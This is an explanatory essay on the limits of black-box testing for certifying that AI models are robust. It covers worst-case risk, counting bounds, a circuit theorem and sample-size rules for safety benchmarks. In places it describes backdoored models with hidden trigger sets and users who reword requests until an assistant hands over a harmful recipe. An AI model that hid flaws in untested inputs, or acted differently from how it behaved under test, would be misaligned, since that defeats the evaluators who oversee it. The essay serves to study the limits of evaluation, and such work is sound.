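# Can black-box testing certify that an AI model is robust to every possible distribution shift?

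## What is tested, what may change, and what a certificate must promise

In black-box testing, a tester sends inputs to an AI model and uses only its outputs to judge how it will behave in use. Developers test this way before they release a model, and outside auditors have often had no other option. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reported that, as far as the public record showed, voluntary external audits of leading proprietary systems had looked mainly at inputs and outputs.

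People usually want a test to tell them how a model will behave in conditions the test didn't cover, such as next month, with other users, or with someone trying to make it misbehave. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in testing and the mix in later use. Whether black-box testing can certify that a model is robust to every such shift depends a good deal on what "robust" and "certify" mean, so the definitions come first.

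### The model, the judge and the tester

Suppose a chat assistant must refuse any request for instructions to make a chemical on its developer's list of toxic chemicals (a "listed request") and must answer every other request. Real policies are less clear-cut, but this example is enough for the argument.

The assistant is a model, which here means a fixed map from inputs to outputs. An input is everything the model receives at once, including the conversation so far, the developer's standing instructions and any attached file. The map may be random. Chat models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and a recipe on the next, but the probability of each stays fixed. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a model this way and requires that nobody retrain or modify it during the evaluation. If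 the developer updates the assistant in March, it is no longer the model that was tested in February.

A judge scores each output with a loss between 0 and 1. For the assistant, a wrong response (a recipe for a listed chemical, or a refusal of a harmless request) has loss 1 and a right one has loss 0. The judge may be a person or a program, and the theory assumes its verdicts are correct. Risk is the model's expected loss under a given distribution of inputs. When every loss is 0 or 1, risk is the error rate under that distribution.

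It follows that a model has no single risk. Suppose the assistant gets everything right except listed requests written in Scots Gaelic, for which it always supplies the recipe. These requests are its trigger set, the inputs on which it behaves differently from an otherwise identical safe model. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes the risk of such a model as

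p × ℓ₁ + (1 − p) × ℓ₀

where p is the share of inputs that fall in the trigger set, ℓ₁ is the average loss there and ℓ₀ is the average loss everywhere else. For the assistant ℓ₁ is 1 and ℓ₀ is 0, so the risk equals p. If one test request in 100,000 is a listed request in Gaelic, the risk in testing is 0.00001. On a forum where word of the gap has got round, the share might be one in ten, and the risk there is 0.1. For a user who sends nothing else it is 1. The model is the same in all three cases.

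A trigger set can exist without anyone planting it. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. An owner in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip, so the test results provide almost no evidence of how that owner's car will perform.

The tester runs the evaluation and decides from its results whether to issue a certificate. With black-box access, the tester can choose inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its internal activations or its training data. White-box access adds the weights and activations. A passive black-box tester draws inputs from a fixed distribution, as when a developer runs a standard set of prompts. An adaptive one chooses each input based on earlier answers. For example, if the assistant gives unreliable answers in French, the tester can try Breton and Gaelic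 next. An adaptive tester can also ignore the answers and sample from a fixed distribution, so any obstacle that stops every adaptive tester also stops every passive one.

### What can change after the test

In the most common kind of shift, called covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right response to each input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. For the assistant, such a shift might bring in more chemistry students or more Gaelic speakers.

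In other cases the correct output changes. After the developer adds a chemical to the list, the assistant should refuse an identically worded request that it should have answered the day before. Researchers often call this concept shift. In practice the two kinds of shift occur together, and a drop in performance is not enough to tell which one caused it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, then applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61% instead of 70%. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, or people with the same recorded characteristics may be more or less likely to have work there. In the second case the old data may be of little use, and somebody has to collect new data in Maryland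 or record more about each person.

Unlimited concept shift would make robustness impossible, however models were tested. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat". The assistant's list could be reversed in the same way. Treat each response as either a refusal or an answer, and let r be the probability that the model refuses a particular request. If refusal is correct, the expected loss on that request is 1 − r. If the standard flips and answering becomes correct, the expected loss is r. These losses add up to 1 for every request, so the model's risks under the two standards also add up to 1, whatever the model or the mix of requests. If both standards are allowed, then, no fixed model can keep its risk below one half under both. A model that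 always gives the same response to a given request can do even worse, because a standard chosen separately for each request could make every response wrong and bring the risk to 1.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that flipping the labels makes two tasks directly contradict each other, even though only the distribution has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no method that learns from data can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Full access to the model's weights would not help, because the requirement itself is impossible to meet. Any sensible question about certification therefore keeps the standard of correctness fixed, so the requests may vary but the list may not.

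This is less restrictive than it may seem. Suppose the assistant should answer a listed request only when it comes from a licensed laboratory. The same words then have two correct responses, which looks like a change of standard. But if the input includes the licence, each input has one correct response, and a rise in the number of laboratories is an ordinary input shift. Cai and colleagues suggest a similar repair for the employment model, which is to search for extra features that make the relation between inputs and outcomes similar in both states. This kind of repair works only if someone has recorded the relevant circumstances.

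The problem remains hard even after the standard is fixed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues studied learners that train on one distribution for use on another. They proved that the covariate-shift assumption is too weak on its own to remove the need for further assumptions.

An adversary may also choose the shift after seeing the model. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023), the adversary has access to the trained model and to the input that is about to reach it, and may replace that input with any other from an allowed set around it, for instance the same picture with slight changes to the pixels. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that the change be small. Its test inputs may be arbitrary, and the adversary who picks them may have white-box access. For the chat assistant,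 the adversary is a user who rewrites a listed request until the assistant gives the recipe, then sends only the version that worked. Ordinary drift in the user population might never produce that wording. The adversary may also know more about the model than the tester did.

### Worst-case risk over a shift set

One quantity covers both ordinary drift and deliberate attack. Let U be the shift set, the collection of deployment distributions that a certificate is meant to cover. The worst-case risk of a model over U is

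sup over Q in U of E_Q[loss]

E_Q[loss] is the model's risk when inputs come from the distribution Q. The supremum ("sup") of the risks over U is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, which in simple cases is the largest risk. A model is robust over U, to a stated tolerance, if its worst-case risk over U is below that tolerance.

The expression comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys a field in which a planner must make a decision, such as how much stock to order, without knowing the probability distribution of demand. The planner defines an "ambiguity set" of distributions that fit the available information and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner step, finding the worst distribution for a given decision, "nature's subproblem". A tester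 faces only this step, because the model is already fixed. The worst Q is chosen with the model known, so an adversary who has studied the model is covered, as long as the distribution the adversary would choose belongs to U.

The choice of U determines how demanding the definition is. If U holds only the test distribution, worst-case risk is the average risk on that distribution, which is 0.00001 for the assistant with the Gaelic gap. Adding the forum to U raises it to 0.1. If U holds every distribution over inputs, it includes one that puts all its weight on the worst request, so the worst-case risk is at least the expected loss on that request. It can't be higher, because an average can't exceed its largest term. With the standard of correctness fixed, "robust to every possible distribution shift" therefore means "acceptable on every input". The assistant's worst-case risk is then 1, and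 it would still be 1 if only one Gaelic sentence made the assistant give the recipe.

Sets such as "all distributions within a stated distance of the test data" lie between these extremes. Kuhn and colleagues describe such sets with an adjustable radius, which can shrink until only the reference distribution is left. Choosing a radius requires a judgement about the world that querying the model cannot provide.

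### Two demands on a certificate

A certificate is a statement that a model's worst-case risk over U is below a stated bound, say 0.01, issued by a procedure that is rarely wrong, whichever model it tests. Someone who declares the assistant safe on a hunch may be right, but the declaration is not a certificate, because guessing does not reliably catch unsafe models.

The procedure must be sound and complete. It is sound if, for every model whose worst-case risk is above the bound, the probability of certifying that model is small, say at most 5%. It is complete if it certifies, with high probability, any model whose worst-case risk is comfortably below the bound. The margin is needed because no reasonable number of queries can distinguish a risk of 0.0099 from one of 0.0101.

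*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets a similar pair of requirements, soundness and completeness. Its algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from deployment, and either outputs a classifier or rejects. Soundness requires that, with high probability, any classifier it outputs has low error on the deployment distribution. Completeness requires that it accept with high probability whenever the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. A black-box tester working before release has no deployment sample, but it also needs both requirements, because a tester can satisfy soundness alone by never certifying anything. A tester that ignores the model and certifies at random 5% of the time is just as useless, yet it is sound if bad models may be certified up to 5% of the time. A certificate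 is informative only if good models receive it clearly more often than bad ones.

Soundness limits the chance that any given bad model passes, but most certified models may still be bad. Suppose 1,000 models are tested and 990 are bad. A procedure that passes 5% of bad models and every good one will certify about 50 bad models and 10 good ones. To estimate the chance that a certified model is good, a buyer also needs to know what share of the tested models were good.

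Engineers who verify neural networks mathematically use the word "sound" more strictly. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier sound if the number it computes from the network's weights is never below the worst violation of the rule in question. Such a verifier has no error rate, while a black-box tester who works from a sample of answers can generally promise only to be rarely wrong.

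In ordinary talk, "certification" often refers to an easier task, such as estimating average performance, ranking models or finding faults. Estimating average performance means finding the risk under one known distribution. Wu and colleagues point out that random sampling from that distribution is enough for this, whatever the model is like inside. Ranking means determining which of two models does better. An assistant that errs on one test request in 1,000 ranks above one that errs on one in 100, but both may hand over the recipe in Gaelic. In fault-finding, one recipe for a listed chemical proves that the assistant can fail, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that it can't. Gokavarapu and colleagues describe the step from a failed attack to a robust model as confusing "failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier", that is, with a claim about all inputs. All three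 tasks are useful, but a tester can do each of them well without being able to certify anything.

Whether certification is possible depends on the set of shifts, the class of models the tester must consider possible, and the access allowed. Wu and colleagues get opposite answers within one framework by changing the goal and the class of models. For a known, finite collection of distributions that overlap enough, a tester can estimate the risk under all of them at once from a manageable number of queries, without assuming anything about the model. If the goal is instead to bound the number of failures over all inputs, black-box testing does not work even for models as simple as small logic circuits, although it does for some very narrow classes of function. Wu and colleagues' tester knows exactly which distributions matter, whereas Srivastava's has no access to the deployment distribution,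 which is closer to a developer's position just before a release.

Requiring robustness to every possible shift makes U as large as it can be, and black-box access gives the tester the least evidence. If the tester also knows nothing about how the developer built the assistant, the class of models contains every map from requests to responses, including one that is perfect except on a single sentence of Gaelic.

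## Why no finite test can rule out failure on every input

An assistant that is perfect except on one sentence of Gaelic is enough to defeat any tester who can send only a small part of the possible requests. The argument has three premises:

1. If a certificate covers every distribution of inputs, it covers the distribution that puts all its weight on one input. Worst-case risk therefore equals the worst expected loss on any single input.
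2. A finite test leaves some inputs untried.
3. For any record of queries and answers, some possible model gives the same answers and fails on an untried input.

If these conditions hold and the untried inputs greatly outnumber the tried ones, no tester can meet both demands on a certificate, because a tester who reliably certifies flawless models will be almost as likely to certify some model that fails.

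### From every distribution to every input

Write ℓ(x) for the model's expected loss on input x. The reduction from distributions to inputs is the equation

sup over all Q of E_Q[ℓ(x)] = sup over all x of ℓ(x)

The equation holds because an average can't exceed its largest term and because each input has an allowed distribution that always produces it. Kuhn and colleagues give the same equation for planning problems in which the planner knows which outcomes can occur but nothing about how often they do. They call this collection of distributions a "support-only" ambiguity set.

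The equation still holds if the developer excludes some inputs. Suppose the certificate covers only requests in English. Worst-case risk is then the highest expected loss on any English request, so fewer inputs count, but failure on any one of them still rules out certification. A less demanding certificate has to limit the share of requests that particular inputs can make up.

### The T/N bound

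Wu and colleagues state that if the tester assumes nothing about a model, another model can agree with any finite test record and differ arbitrarily on the tasks the tester left out. This doesn't quite prove that certification fails, because a tester who picks inputs at random might miss a flaw in one test and catch it in the next. The proof needs a single flawed model that would pass most of these random tests, and a counting argument is enough to find one.

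Suppose there are N possible inputs and the tester can send at most T queries. Let f₀ be a model with loss 0 on every input. For each input i, let fᵢ be a model that gives the same outputs as f₀ except on i, where its loss is 1. The worst-case risk is 0 for f₀ and 1 for every fᵢ, so a good tester should certify f₀ and reject the other N models.

Suppose the tester certifies f₀ with probability a. The tester may use chance and may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. Imagine, though, that the tester makes all the necessary coin flips before the test begins. The coin flips then determine which inputs the tester will send to f₀. If i is not among them, a test of fᵢ with the same coin flips runs in exactly the same way. The first query is the same, so the answer is the same, so the second query is the same, and so on up to the verdict. The two tests can differ only if the tester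 queries i, and therefore

P(tester certifies fᵢ) ≥ a − P(tester queries i when testing f₀)

It remains to find an input that the tester seldom queries. Add up the probabilities of being queried over all N inputs. The total is the expected number of different inputs in the test, which is at most T, so the average probability is at most T/N. At least one input has a probability no higher than the average. For that input,

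P(tester certifies fᵢ) ≥ a − T/N

Suppose the inputs are strings of 40 binary digits, so that N = 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, and the tester runs T = 1 billion tests. Then T/N is about 0.09%. A tester who certifies the flawless model 95% of the time also certifies some one-flaw model at least 94.9% of the time. If the tester instead ensures that no bad model passes more than 5% of the time, the flawless model can pass at most 5.09% of the time, which is barely better than certifying 5% of models at random.

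To certify the flawless model 95% of the time and every one-flaw model at most 5% of the time, the tester must query at least 90% of the possible inputs (T/N ≥ 0.9). That is about 990 billion queries, which would take 31 years at a thousand queries a second.

The bound is also the best possible. A tester can pick T different inputs at random and certify the model if it fails on none of them. This procedure always certifies f₀, and it certifies each one-flaw model with probability exactly 1 − T/N. Adaptive testing can't improve on it, because until the tester tests the flawed input, the model gives the same answers as a flawless one.

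Srivastava reaches the same bound by placing the flaw at random. Each input gets a random number between 0 and 1 and belongs to the trigger set if its number is below ε. A formula generates the numbers so that any m of them are independent, which means a tester who sends m queries learns nothing from earlier misses about where to look next. However the tester chooses the queries, the probability of hitting the trigger set is at most mε, which is T/N when ε = 1/N and m = T.

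Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, found a related limit on testing whether a training algorithm is stable, meaning that leaving one example out of its training data rarely changes the trained model's prediction by much. Their tester can run the algorithm and examine the models it produces, but can't read the algorithm's code. The tester must also keep the chance of certifying an unstable algorithm below a fixed level, whatever the algorithm and the data. Suppose that level is 5%, "rarely" means at most 1% of the time, and the tester can train on a full-sized data set at most 100 times. By their formula, even a perfectly stable algorithm then has at most a 13.7% chance of being certified. More training runs would raise this limit, but Luo and Barber conclude that when data are also scarce, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that is valid for every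 algorithm.

### Theorem 3.10: a small circuit can hide the flaw

Knowing a limit on a model's size doesn't help a tester exclude the one-flaw model, at least for Boolean circuits. Wu and colleagues show this in Theorem 3.10 of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The result matters because the one-flaw model may look contrived, and a tester might hope to exclude it if real systems have some limit on their complexity.

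A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates. Here it takes n binary digits and returns a 0 or a 1, where 1 marks a failure on that input. The tester can query the circuit and has to estimate how many of the 2^n inputs fail, to within a margin M. The estimate must be within the margin at least two thirds of the time for every circuit up to a certain size, and that size need only be a fixed multiple of n. The theorem says that for large enough n no tester can do this with T queries if

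T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

The proof starts with a coin flip that decides which circuit the tester gets. If the coin lands heads, the circuit never fails, and if it lands tails, the circuit fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, treating each input as a whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

A deterministic tester makes a fixed list of at most T queries when testing the circuit that never fails. Each query falls inside at most 2M + 1 of the possible blocks, so the list touches at most T × (2M + 1) blocks. There are roughly 2^n possible blocks, and by the condition above, the list touches no more than about a quarter of them. So with a probability of about three quarters or more, a circuit with a block of failures returns only zeros during the test, just as a perfect circuit would.

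After seeing only zeros, the tester still has to give an estimate. An estimate of M or less is too low by more than M for the circuit with 2M + 1 failures, and an estimate greater than M is too high by more than M for the circuit with none. The coin made the two circuits equally likely, so the tester is wrong at least half the time. The overall chance of error is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 the theorem allows.

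Yao's principle extends the result to testers who use chance. A randomised tester in effect picks a fixed rule at random. Every fixed rule errs at least 3/8 of the time against the randomly drawn circuit, so the randomised tester does too. Since its error rate averages at least 3/8 over the possible circuits, it must err at least 3/8 of the time on at least one of them.

The last step is to check that the flawed circuit is small. It only has to compare the input with the start and end of the block to determine whether it lies between them, inclusive. Each comparison takes a few gates per digit, so the total grows in proportion to n. The failures form a block because a circuit that failed on scattered, arbitrary inputs might need separate wiring for each one.

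With n = 40, T = 10^9 and M = 100, the block contains 201 inputs. T × 201 is 201 billion, which is below 2^38 (about 275 billion), so the condition holds. Each zero rules out at most 201 of the roughly one trillion places where the block could be. A billion zeros therefore rule out at most about 18% of them, and the tester's chance of error is at least 41%. By a rough count, 120 gates are enough for the flawed circuit, so its wiring diagram would fit on a page or two. Even so, a billion answers from it can leave the tester unable to tell whether it fails on 201 inputs or none.

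The theorem is about counting failures, but the same circuits also prevent a tester from certifying robustness, because their worst-case risks are 0 and 1. If the block shrinks to one input, the circuit only has to check whether its input equals a particular number, which takes fewer than a hundred gates for 40 digits. The T/N bound therefore applies even if the tester knows that the model is that small. Wu and colleagues prove this theorem only for circuits, but they expect similar results for neural networks and for transformers, the design behind most chat models.

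### Small input spaces and random outputs

A finite test can cover every input when there are few enough of them. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Wayne points out that a programmer can prove a function correct by trying all its inputs if the set of inputs is finite.

Even then, the proof covers only the system the programmer ran. Regehr's *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness* describes a C function that should return its argument for every whole number from −5 to 5, but whose body is empty. It happened to return all 11 correct answers when compiled in the ordinary way. After Regehr switched on the compiler's optimiser, it returned 18 for 0 and 17 for 1. A developer who tests a small AI model on every input and then moves it to different hardware takes a similar risk.

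Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

Chat models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and a tester sending a thousand a second could try them all in 29 days. Trying every three-token prompt would take about 4,000 years. There are about 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of English, and a billion queries would cover one part in 10^4,690 of them.

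Random outputs require more testing, because one query can't show everything the model might do with an input. If the assistant responds to some request with a recipe once in 1,000 tries, ten tries have only a 1% chance of showing it, and the tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance.

Wu and colleagues consider m inputs, on each of which the model fails with a probability slightly above or below one half. They calculate that estimating all m failure rates to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² queries. As in the T/N proof, some input gets no more than its share of the queries, here 1/m of them, and it takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell whether a slightly biased coin favors heads or tails. Estimating only the highest failure rate also takes on the order of m/ε² queries, because any of the inputs might be the worst. With ε = 0.01, the tester needs roughly 10,000 queries per input, ignoring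 constant factors.

A certificate may also allow a small failure rate that matters in practice. The request that produces a recipe once in 1,000 tries has an expected loss of 0.001, which satisfies a bound of 0.01, but someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the recipe.

### Are such models and such shifts realistic?

Many people would object that trained models are not arbitrary functions. If the assistant refuses a listed request in 50 different wordings, it will probably refuse the 51st. Programmers had a similar dispute at a 1969 NATO conference in Rome, where Alan Perlis argued that much of the complexity of programs is spurious (Buxton and Randell, eds., 1970, *Software Engineering Techniques*). He thought a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem, and the hard part was finding the right ones.

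Perlis's hope is justified for some kinds of model. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives examples of model classes and types of adversarial input change for which a finite number of queries is enough to certify a model. Wu and colleagues also describe a narrow class of functions in which any wrong function is wrong so often that random sampling reveals it.

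The tester still needs a reason to believe that the model belongs to such a class, and the test results can't provide all of it. A well-behaved model would give a billion correct answers, but so could a model that fails on one untested input. The rest of the reason has to come from elsewhere, for instance from how the developer trained the model, and the certificate is only as good as that reason. Wu and colleagues advise testers to state the assumptions about the task family on which a guarantee depends, and it makes sense to state the assumptions about the model too.

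The objection to the one-flaw model is much weaker when a tester can't rule out sabotage. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved a related limit for a gatekeeper who may read a program's code and must decide whether the program will ever do something forbidden. He then ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to contradict the gatekeeper, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it seldom arose in programs that nobody had designed to produce it. For AI models, Srivastava points to published work on backdoors in language models, where someone has deliberately arranged for a rare trigger to change the model's behaviour.

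Dijkstra wanted every multiplication the multiplier was built to perform to be correct, even though it would perform practically none of them in its lifetime, because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. The same reasoning applies to the objection that few users need protection from every shift. A hospital that uses the assistant to draft letters will never send it a trillion different requests, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will send.

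That reply seems hasty in the hospital's case, because not knowing which requests will come up is different from expecting the worst ones. Srivastava shows that if each input is put in the trigger set at random with probability ε, any distribution chosen without regard to the set gives it an average probability of ε. Suppose one input, chosen at random from 1.1 trillion, is bad, and the hospital sends a million different requests. Its chance of ever sending the bad input is about one in a million, so it has little use for a certificate that covers every distribution.

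The worst case matters much more when the inputs depend on where the flaw is. Attackers search for the flaw, and forum users share the wording that triggers it. Inputs can also concentrate on a flaw without malice. If a self-driving car handles snow badly, an owner in a snowy region will encounter that weakness on nearly every trip. Someone who can rule out such concentrations may be able to use a certificate for a narrower set of shifts, and Wu and colleagues' result for overlapping distributions shows that narrower certificates can be feasible.

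### Why one failure counts for more than a billion passes

Robustness to every shift is a claim about all inputs, so one input on which the model fails refutes it, and anyone can confirm the failure by running that input again. No single input can prove the claim in the same way. If a model has 2^40 possible inputs, or about 1,099.5 billion, and answers a billion different ones correctly, it could be flawless, or it could fail on exactly one of the remaining 1,098.5 billion.

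A tester's confidence that the model is flawless may hardly change either. Suppose the tester starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be flawless or to have one flaw in a random place. After a billion clean answers, the probability that it is flawless rises from 50% to 50.02%. If the alternative is instead a random block of 201 failures, and the tester spaces the queries to cover as many blocks as possible, the probability rises to 55%. In both cases, one failure would bring it to zero. These figures depend on the starting assumptions. A tester who thought any flaw would probably affect a tenth of all inputs would be nearly certain after a few hundred clean answers.

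When outputs are random, the tester should reproduce a failure before relying on it. A single bad answer shows only that the model can fail on that input, and the certificate may allow an expected loss of 0.01 there. If the tester sends the same input three more times and the model fails each time, its failure rate on that input is almost certainly above 0.01, because a model with a rate of 0.01 or lower would fail all three repeats at most once in a million times. Repeating the inputs that the model passed can't certify it in the same way, because this provides no evidence about the inputs that the tester never sent.

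The asymmetry also depends on what the rule requires. Pérez-Acle proves that watching a program will eventually reveal any violation of a prohibition, such as "never open the safe", although no procedure can clear every safe program. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, no general method can confirm a violation either, because a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow. Violations of the chat assistant's rule are easier to confirm, because a judge can mark each response as right or wrong when it arrives.

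Programmers often quote Dijkstra's remark that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from the multiplier example and used it to argue for looking inside the mechanism. The remark is too strong for a small enough system, where testing every input can show the absence of bugs. It holds for the multiplier and for any assistant that accepts prompts of ordinary length, because they have too many possible inputs to test.

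*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) connects this asymmetry to a difference between mainstream AI research and safety research. Mainstream research tries to show what a system can do, for which successful examples are good evidence, while safety research has to show what nobody can make the system do. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, the paper recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a model got wrong are more informative than its score of 99.9%. A conjecture that has survived hard tests may deserve more confidence than an untested one, but it is still a conjecture about the inputs that nobody has tried.

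Evaluations for dangerous capabilities have the same imbalance. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely produces statistically rigorous evidence that it can't. They propose replacing the claim that a capability is absent with the claim that the model's true success rate is below a set threshold, which they test by counting successes in a series of independent trials. A finite number of trials can support this claim because it concerns how often the model succeeds under fixed conditions and allows for rare successes.

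## What a clean test result shows when conditions stay the same

Testing can support a claim about how often a model fails if the model is used under the same conditions in which it was tested. Suppose the chat assistant's test requests come from the same distribution as its requests in deployment, and the tester draws each one independently and uses none that the assistant saw in training. Worst-case risk is then the assistant's average failure rate, and the lowest limit the tester can certify for that rate depends on the number of tests.

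### The zero-failure bound

If a model fails on a share p of requests, it passes one random test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the rate at which a model would have only a 5% chance of passing all n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

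To certify that the assistant fails on less than 1% of requests, the tester needs 299 passes in a row. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 passes, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. By the same arithmetic, Srivastava finds that a tester needs about 3/ε random queries to have a 95% chance of hitting a trigger set that makes up a share ε of the test distribution.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, which passes a model that fails on 1% or more of requests at most 5% of the time. The procedure is less reliable at passing safe models. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still fails at least one of the 299 tests about 26% of the time. If the tester instead runs 473 tests and allows one failure, a model with a 1% failure rate still passes at most 5% of the time, but one with a 0.1% failure rate passes 92% of the time. The tester has to choose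 the rule before seeing any results.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. At one in a million, a billion uses produce 1,000 failures on average, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. A thousand needless refusals may be tolerable, but a thousand recipes for listed chemicals are not. The tester would need 3 billion passes to show that a billion uses will produce fewer than one failure on average.

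Repeating a request also raises the chance of getting at least one harmful answer, even when the chance on each try is low. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens partly by chance and answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

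The bound assumes independent tests, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. A model that passes one prompt in a family will probably pass the others, so the later prompts provide less evidence. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 299 prompts provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

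It also matters whether a test result counts prompts or responses. Kaur recounts that Anthropic reported in Claude 2's model card that four of 328 prompts had produced worrying responses, after sampling five responses to each prompt. The figure that matters to users is the share of the 1,640 responses that were bad, which can't be calculated from the number of prompts.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

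An upper limit doesn't tell a tester how much more confident to be after a clean result. In her July preprint, Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a worse model would produce the result divided by the chance that a better model would. If the worse model fails at rate p and the better one at half that rate, the ratio for n passes is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The tester updates the odds that the model is the worse one by multiplying them by Λ₀. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

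AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. On a test of that size, if the worse model fails 1% of the time, it has a 0.5% chance of passing everything, against 7.4% for the better model, which fails half as often. The ratio is 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds that the tested model is the worse one nearly fourteenfold. If the worse model fails 0.1% of the time, the chances are 59% and 77%, and the ratio is 0.77. At one failure in 100,000, both models pass more than 99% of the time, and the ratio is 0.997. A clean result distinguishes the models less as the harm gets rarer, because each model becomes more likely to pass.

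For small p, Λ₀ is close to e^(−np/2), so a clean result halves the odds only if p is at least about 1.39/n. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials, which makes the minimum p about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 72,000 uses. For rarer types of harm, no clean result within that limit can halve the odds, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on evidence other than benchmarks. She doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, because the true rates are largely unknown.

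The exact boundary depends on the tester's settings. If she can run a million trials, it falls to 1.4 in a million. Comparing the worse model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, would halve the boundary. But reducing the rate tenfold still takes ten times as many tests.

Kaur gives equal weight to what benchmarks can do. Above the boundary, a test of practical size is enough, and the developer can calculate that size in advance. The table shows how many passes in a row she requires when the worse model fails at the rate shown at the top of the column and the better model fails half as often.

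| What a clean result should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give the worse model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row to use depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts with even odds and thinks releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a good one, the regulator needs the bottom row. For a harm that occurs in 1% of uses, that row requires 915 prompts, which a small team could write and run.

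Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In her example, with 520 prompts and a worse model that fails 1% of the time, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. However, both results in this example favour the better model. The worse model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so exactly one failure is nearly seven times as likely to come from the better one. Her general point still holds. One failure refutes the claim that a model never fails, but it is compatible with a claim about how often the model fails and can even support it.

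### Eight benchmarks measured against these numbers

Kaur also used her formulas to calculate what eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items could detect at various assumed failure rates. She didn't run any models on the suites.

Comparing two models was harder. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a test the size of XSTest (250 prompts) has a 14.9% chance of detecting the difference. That chance is 18.7% for HarmBench, 22.6% for AdvBench and 59.3% for SafetyBench, the largest. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. When the worse model fails 8% of the time, half of the suites are large enough.

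The suites are better at setting an upper limit on a single model's failure rate. Seven of the eight have the 299 items needed for a limit of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on AdvBench and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench gives an upper limit of 0.57%, which would still allow 5.7 million failures in a billion uses.

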